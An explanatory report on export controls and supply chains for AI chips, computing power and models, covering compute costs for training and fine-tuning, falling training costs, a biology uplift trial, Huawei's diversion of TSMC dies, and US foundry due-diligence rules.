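# Controlling the supply of AI chips, computing power and models to limit who gains dangerous capabilities

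## How chips and models reach the people who use them

Supply controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules and precautions that governments and companies use to limit who can get AI chips, computing power and finished models, in order to keep dangerous capabilities away from particular states, organisations and people. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running models. A developer trains a model on thousands of these chips in a data centre, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run and alter the model. The legal controls described here are mostly American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on chips.

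### From chip design to model user

A chip starts as a design. Nvidia is the leading designer, and AMD competes with it. Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Most designers own no factories, so they lay out the circuit with specialised software and send the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Samsung also makes leading-edge chips, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Foundries depend in turn on toolmakers. Their most exacting machine is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns on silicon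 with light of very short wavelength and is made only by the Dutch company ASML.

The foundry makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A logic die is little use for AI unless data reaches it quickly, so each one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies. Packaging then joins the two. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, explains that this is done because conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. A stoppage at the foundry would therefore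 take almost four months to affect deliveries.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, and server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, mount the finished chips on boards and install the boards in servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how some customers buy from Nvidia itself, some from a server builder, and some through distributors, who rarely deal with the final customer and sell to resellers instead. The servers go into a data centre, whose owner either uses them or rents them out as a cloud provider. The cloud customer may be a model developer. The developer's own customers either send requests to a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

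The fewer firms there are at a link in the supply chain, the easier that link is to control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100, which is the amount a firm with 90% of a market contributes (0.9² × 10,000).

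Comparing the owners of data centres requires a different measure, because their chips differ in power. Epoch AI converts each owner's chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that, on this measure, the five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

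| Link | What it hands on | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Tools for laying out circuits | Three firms, 74% | Akimitsu |
| Chip design | The layout of the chip | One firm supplies about 86% of AI chips | Akimitsu |
| Manufacturing tools | Machines for the foundry | ASML, all EUV scanners; five firms, 70% of chipmaking equipment overall | Akimitsu |
| Foundry | Logic dies | TSMC, about 90% of advanced production | Epoch AI |
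| Memory | HBM stacks | Three firms, the whole market; the largest has about 57% | Akimitsu |
| Packaging | Finished chips | TSMC, about 90% | Akimitsu |
| Server builder | Working servers | Several large builders | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Distributor and reseller | Delivery to the customer | A few large distributors, many small resellers | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Data centre | Computing power | Five US firms, 71% | Epoch AI |
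| Cloud provider | Rented time on chips | Three firms, 63% | Akimitsu |
| Model developer | Answers, or the weights | Largest provider has 19% of use on one platform | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu's study is a working paper by one economist, and several of its shares come from market analysts whose numbers shift from quarter to quarter. The last row is the weakest because it counts traffic on OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many models. There is little doubt, though, that few companies handle the stages from the EUV scanner to the packaging plant and many handle those from the reseller onwards. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper on verifying international AI agreements, bases its proposal for tracking every new chip on the argument that so few plants exist that inspectors could watch them all.

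AI chip designers can get around a shortage of advanced logic dies more easily than a shortage of memory or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but about 12% of advanced logic dies. A later Epoch post puts their share of packaging at 80–85%. Phones and laptops also use advanced logic, so an AI chip designer short of dies can outbid a phone maker. Nobody outside AI buys much of the memory or packaging, so a designer short of either has to wait for new capacity. In May 2026, Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

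China has its own, smaller supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold. By then, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of computing power, at least by rated performance. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

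### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Training starts from weights with random values. The developer's software feeds the model text one fragment, or token, at a time, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this trillions of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with far fewer examples, to add a skill or change a behavior, which can include its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. The chips pass the input through the model once for each token of the answer.

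As a rule of thumb, training and full fine-tuning take about six FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per weight per token, and running a model takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If each chip sustains 40% of that rate, 10,000 of them would finish the training run in about 17 days. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes a hundred-thousandth as much arithmetic, equivalent to about 42 hours on one chip, although the work would need several chips to fit in memory. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes the equivalent of about half a second on one chip.

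The computing power needed to run a model grows with the number of users. If 100 million people each used this model to generate 10,000 tokens a day, the service would need nearly 6,000 H100s running around the clock. In practice it would need more, because chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them. But one person with a single purpose could run the model on one Nvidia H200, because the model takes up 100 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per weight and the chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. So a limit on chips that stops an actor from training a model may not stop it from running one.

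### Build, rent or obtain

An actor can gain a capability in three ways. It can build a model on chips it owns, as Google does, train one on rented computing power, or obtain one that someone else has built.

Lawyers call the second route remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines this as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without ever receiving the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power this way. Together with xAI, they probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide, according to a best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), US rules in the mid-2020s barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI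 chips but seemed to let them rent such chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the leading importers during the same period. BIS now maintains that its rules already forbade such rentals. Rentals are easier to control than sales in one respect, because the provider can end a rental, while a chip keeps working after it is sold.

An actor taking the third route may download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed one, or pay to use a closed model over the internet. It may also distil a model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs to gain some of its abilities. A customer of a closed model receives only its outputs, and the developer can refuse a request or close the account. The developer has no such control over someone who holds the weights. A group can also combine routes by downloading a model and fine-tuning it on a few rented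 chips, which costs far less than training one from scratch.

### Dangerous capabilities and the actors in question

Here, a dangerous capability is an ability to give serious help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or military tasks. Serious help goes beyond what a search engine or textbook already offers and gets someone past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it, or work out why an attempt to grow a pathogen keeps failing. The same abilities help people repair software and develop vaccines, so most proposals try to limit access to them rather than abolish them.

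The US government has mostly justified its chip controls on military grounds. When BIS expanded them in December 2024, it cited advanced weapon systems and the military applications of AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Guidance from May 2025 also named weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

Rival states, from the US point of view, are chiefly those in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies tied to those states are harder to recognise. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias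 of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the US Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send it controlled goods. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

Few organised criminals, terrorist groups or individuals could assemble thousands of chips, and they are more likely to use or download an existing model. Rules that sort buyers by country and headquarters will also often miss them, because a fraud ring, for example, may operate from a country that can import chips freely. Developers who release models therefore have more influence over them than export officials do.

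### Two sides of provenance

Provenance is the documented or measurable record of where a chip or model came from and who has held it. Sellers, and officials checking on them, want to know where a chip went after the sale so they can detect diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its export terms forbid. Avellar and Grunewald propose following a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and intake records to the building where they end up, but they concede that tracing every chip through resellers is not feasible and that people can forge documents.

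Buyers, including government agencies, may need to check where their chips come from. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises May 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that using Chinese-designed AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking US rules. BIS advised users to confirm first with the supplier that the chips had all the required authorisations. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports a proposal that, from 23 December 2027, would bar US agencies from buying semiconductor products traceable to three named Chinese makers, with some exceptions.

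Models are harder to trace than chips, which have serial numbers and can each be in only one place. A thief can make an identical copy of a model's weight file and leave the original where it was. An investigator who finds an unexpectedly capable model has to work out whether its maker trained it from scratch, fine-tuned a downloaded model, stole it or distilled it from the outputs of a competitor's model.

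### The dates of US controls

BIS issued its first sweeping controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* dates this decision to "about a year" before November 2026. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026, in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2026). An interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS was still taking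 comments on the interim rule in early December 2026.

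## Working out what each actor needs to gain a capability

A supply control works only against an actor who needs what it restricts. Anyone designing a control therefore has to start by working out what chips, money and skill each actor would need to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), fine-tune an existing model, or run one at scale.

### What each task takes

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak rate would take about 69 million hours to do that much arithmetic, so a developer who wanted the model in three months would need about 32,000 of them. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. That excludes staff, data and the many experiments that come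 before the final run. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about 5× a year, so an actor aiming for the frontier needs more of it each year.

Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights requires roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes in all, which would fill twenty H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice an actor would rent three servers of eight chips, for about two hours if the training set had 100 million tokens. Some methods adjust only a small set of added weights and need fewer chips.

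A criminal group running the same 100-billion-weight model might want a billion tokens a day, enough for a million messages of 1,000 tokens each. That takes about 6 H100s at 40% of peak rate, or 23 at a more cautious 10%. At the same assumed price, the tasks compare as follows:

| Task | H100s | Cost of chip time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model (10²⁶ FLOP) | 32,000 for three months | $140 million | A large, experienced engineering team |
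| Fine-tune on 100 billion tokens | 240 for a week | $83,000 | A small team that has trained models before |
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 24 for two hours | $100 | One competent programmer with good examples |
| Run a service for 100 million people | 6,000 or more | At least $100 million a year | An operations team |
| Generate a billion tokens a day | 6 to 23 | $100,000 to $400,000 a year | A systems administrator |
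| Run a model for one person | 1 (an H200, for its memory) | $18,000 a year, less if used part-time | Following public instructions |

Money does not guarantee that an actor can train a powerful model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training on a large cluster is a difficult engineering problem, and that an actor with plenty of chips may still fail.

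### What each actor lacks

| Actor | Training a frontier model | Fine-tuning | Running at scale | Scarcest need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rival state | Feasible, if it can gather the chips and engineers | Easy | Feasible, but uses chips it could train on | Advanced chips in quantity |
| Company tied to a rival state | Only with heavy backing or rented chips | Easy | For a limited number of customers | Chips, or a provider willing to rent them |
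| Criminal or terrorist group | Out of reach | Feasible with downloaded or stolen weights | Feasible on a few servers | A capable model, and expertise in the harmful task |
| Individual | Out of reach | Small jobs only | For personal use | The same, plus time and materials |

Chip controls mainly affect the first two rows, and even there they are rarely a complete barrier. A training run on 32,000 H100s would use only about 3% of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Those chips belong to many companies and are not all equally good for training, but a country with that many can probably manage a run of this size. It doesn't have enough chips to do many such runs, carry out the experiments that lead up to them, and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time. Smaller states such as North Korea start with much less computing power.

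Criminal groups and individuals depend on models trained by others. If they cannot get a capable one, they have to wait until training a comparable model becomes cheap enough.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Training does become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe the trend with a quantity they call compute investment efficiency, the performance that a developer gets for each dollar spent on computing power for training. It has two parts. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, turns an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, turns those operations into performance *p*:

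p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

The improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, so the actor already spending the most moves further ahead (the performance effect).

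Pilz and colleagues trace both effects through three actors: a large investor working at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency rises, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has models that do much more than X. If X is dangerous, a few developers whom a government can watch therefore have it first, and developers and governments can use the time before it spreads to study the danger and prepare defences.

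For simplicity, the model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors share the efficiency gains, and that actors use only models they train themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions widens the leaders' advantage. OpenAI's training spending rose from about $4.6 million on GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly as much as $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023, and frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. Relaxing the third can eliminate the advantage, because an actor who downloads or steals the leader's weights does not have to wait to gain the capability.

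### Where a lead gives protection and where it does not

A lead is most useful where extra performance keeps adding benefits and the leader can use it to protect others. For example, the developer with the strongest model can search widely used software for flaws and warn its owners before someone with a weaker model finds the same flaws. The owners still have to install the fixes in time.

The argument fails where a fixed level of capability is enough to do great harm. Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen needs only a model good enough for the work, and a better model elsewhere does not undo the result. In protein prediction, for example, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In a field like this, the leaders' advantage provides little beyond some time before others reach the dangerous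 level.

A developer's lead also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and richer developers have had almost no room to improve on that since. Others can catch up completely on such tasks, although the leader can still run more copies of its model.

Some dangerous capabilities may not require a large investor. DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in about three days. Controls that work by counting chips cannot restrict specialised biological models of this size, for which the scarce inputs are more likely to be data and expertise.

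For general-purpose models, *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how the access effect erodes controls based on computing power. Suppose a government monitors every training run above a certain size. As efficiency improves, a dangerous model can be trained below that size, so the government has to lower the threshold and monitor more people. Later, the model can be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train it, this kind of control would probably become infeasible.

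### How fast the cost of training falls

How long that takes depends on how fast the cost falls. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will cost $100 million / *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

| g | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.7 million | 6.3 years |
| 6 | $0.46 million | 3.9 years |
| 16 | $24,000 | 2.5 years |

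A cost of $3.7 million would keep out nearly all individuals but not a well-funded criminal group, whereas many households can afford $24,000.

These rates come from published estimates. The figure of 3 is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives about 6. The figure of 16 is the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A weighted average of the same data is near 60. At that rate, the $100 million capability would cost under $500 after three years.

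These estimates all measure the fall in the amount of arithmetic needed, so the example assumes that the price of chip time stays constant. If hardware costs also fell by 30% a year, the three-year figures would be about a third as large, and $3.7 million would become $1.3 million.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and phases of training. MIRI notes that the 2024 figure covers models from 2012 to 2023 and includes only gains from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's own estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

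The methods differ too. Ho and colleagues first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, for each of 179 models. They then related the score to the training computation *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* measures how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimate Δb at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6. The weak point is *k*, because they could estimate it only from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply reductions of 5× and 4× a year, and the third implies 20×. Their overall range is 1× to 50×.

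MIRI's method is simpler. Its researcher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score, the researcher found the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and the slopes range from about 2× a year to almost 30,000×, so the median is safer to use than the average. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the fast rates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training computation, and came out about seven and a half months later.

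The two groups also disagree about distillation. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, because the computation spent on the larger "teacher" model is not counted in the smaller one's total. MIRI included them, reasoning that people trying to catch up will use whatever models exist. MIRI's choice is more realistic for supply controls, but an actor who cannot obtain a stronger model's outputs may not benefit from the faster rate. Restricting access to models could therefore also slow the fall in the computation needed for training. The size of this effect is hard to tell, since Ho and colleagues got similar results in an appendix that included distilled models.

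A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave two reasons the estimate might be too high: newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. The same critic accepted that 3× was too low for actors catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year on MIRI's measure. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

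Other evidence suggests that small actors gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. If most progress favours larger runs in this way, an academic laboratory or a small company gets only part of the benefit. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a frontier run, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found such scale effects to be negligible.

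In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models to draw a curve of the high scores developers reached with each amount of pre-training, then checked whether later models rose above it. On four of six benchmarks the curve stayed accurate to within 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the curve kept rising with later models. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year in all areas. But the curve leaves out rare models with exceptional scores, and one unusually efficient model is enough to spread a capability if others can copy how it was made.

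No single value of *g* is very reliable, so a government planning a control could reasonably use the range from 3 to 16. In that range, a capability that costs $100 million to train would stay too expensive for actors with $100,000 for roughly two and a half to six years. That period would probably be shorter if anyone published the weights.

### The price of running a model

An actor who already has a model, or can pay to use one, cares about the price of running it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token. They found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked at open-weight models, which have thin profit margins because any provider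 can offer them. After they also removed the effect of cheaper chips, the cost still fell about 3× a year.

That is well below MIRI's figures for training and matches the oldest estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) regards the cost of running a model as the better measure of efficiency and gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate. MIRI's researcher treats it as a small reason to lower the training estimate. But training computation can fall while running costs rise. The newer Qwen model took a tenth of the computation to train but cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

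Other studies report that prices fell much faster, by 9× to 900× a year. Most of them track the price per token, which exaggerates the saving when newer models use more tokens for the same job. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate varied widely with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×.

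Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the top models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling 5× to 10× a year, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost between $1 and $8 in three years, but an actor who insists on the newest capability will need more chips each year. The rising cost matters most to states and large companies, which want the best models for many people at once, whereas a criminal may need only one success. MIRI's researcher cites a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each.

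### From access to ability

A person who can use a capable model may still be unable to do what it describes. This matters most in biology, where laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had no access to language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless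 stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

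The transcripts help explain why the benefit was so small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and novices would struggle to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed, and 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

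The trial is too small to rule out a serious effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to finish without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results still make a very large effect on untrained people unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, and people have had more practice using them.

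The participants were also novices, so the result does not show what could be done by a state programme or a group that includes a trained biologist, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. But Hong and colleagues made the task easier than a real attacker's by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, and by letting participants practise the steps separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and DNA, which is why Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders for when the knowledge is widely available.

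## Controlling who can manufacture AI chips

A state that wants to train its own frontier models needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few plants can make them. The US government uses this bottleneck by restricting the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers can buy, and by making foundries elsewhere check whose chips they are producing.

### What China can make for itself

Chinese companies can design useful AI chips but have trouble making them in large numbers. Huawei's Ascend 910C roughly matches Nvidia's older H100, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China's ruling party. The committee campaigns for tighter controls, but its 2026 report brings together much of the public evidence on Chinese production.

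The hardest machine to replace is the lithography scanner. The Dutch government, working with the US government, has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners out of China since 2019. The country's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which must expose a layer several times to print the finest features. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips this way, but not denser 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee also writes that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. It almost certainly doesn't count 7-nanometre chips as advanced, since the same report describes factories making them for phones and AI.

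US and allied rules restrict DUV scanners only for some Chinese factories, and the other factories bought many of them while they could. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The country spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One building is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic, while the other is allowed to import tools because it officially runs only older processes.

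Memory is probably China's next most serious shortage. BIS began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains. China's main memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies, was not yet mass-producing it when the committee wrote, so Chinese AI chips still depended on imported memory.

China has had more help with packaging. In 2016, AMD sold 85% of its only two packaging plants to affiliates of the Chinese company Tongfu for about $371 million. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* points out that controls on the movement of goods cannot recover know-how a company has already sold.

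US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If each matched an H100, that would be enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 1% of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of that year. Output in 2026 was probably higher, because Chinese companies were adding factories. The increase depends largely on yield, the share of dies that work, which SMIC does not publish. On a wafer with room for 60 large dies, raising the yield from 30% to 60% increases the number of working dies from 18 to 36, so a factory could double its output without buying another scanner.

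### How Huawei obtained dies from TSMC

Huawei also obtained chip dies from TSMC in Taiwan. The US foreign direct product rule covers many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and since 2020 it has barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a key die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor.

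According to the committee, TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The figures are compatible, and "more than two million" is the safer one. Huawei's later 910C uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors, or five years of production at the 2025 ceiling, though Huawei would still have needed memory for them. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

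Comparing designs was the check most likely to have caught Sophgo's order. BIS (2022) had advised foundries to search their files for earlier designs from companies on the Entity List and to treat a close match from a new customer as a warning sign. TSMC had designs to compare because it had made chips for Huawei before the ban. It is not publicly known whether Sophgo's files resembled those designs closely enough to count as a match.

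The transistor check in force from October 2023 was weaker. Foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product if it had both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A foundry that delivers bare dies also may not know what memory someone else will add.

### What a foundry now has to check

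Until January 2025, a foundry could largely rely on what the customer told it about a chip's performance, unless something looked suspicious. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and put the burden of overcoming that presumption on the manufacturer.

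The foundry starts with the production process, which it knows for certain. If it makes a logic chip with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything finer, the presumption applies. It then identifies the chip's designer, where that company is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The parent's headquarters matters because a Chinese group can own a design company in another country through several layers of subsidiaries.

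"Approved" designers are those that BIS has vetted and put on a public list. A designer not on the list can be "authorised" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Country Groups A:1 and A:5 (mostly allies), has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry must report to BIS. Either kind of designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement that the chip's performance is below the control limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

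Chips from other designers could qualify if the foundry packaged them itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company approved by BIS could also package the chips and give the confirmation. Chips without high-bandwidth memory could qualify under a separate limit.

BIS based the limit on transistor count because a foundry often cannot judge a chip's performance from the design file, and its contract may forbid it to examine the file. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion corresponds to about 330 square millimetres. The limit applies to the finished package because dies that are each below it can exceed it together. For example, two dies of 200 square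 millimetres have about 18 billion transistors each, or 36 billion in one package.

The count is still an imperfect substitute for performance. The committee objected that a Chinese designer could keep the count just below the limit, leave out high-bandwidth memory and have an allied foundry make a chip that exceeded the performance limits.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exceptions

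The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of that opening. It treats designers differently depending on where they are located and where their ultimate parent is headquartered. The restricted places are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which raise national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns.

| Way to overcome the presumption | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
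|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer states that performance is below the limits | Available | Still available |
| The foundry packages the chip and confirms its transistor count or lack of memory | Available for other designers | Closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a restricted place |
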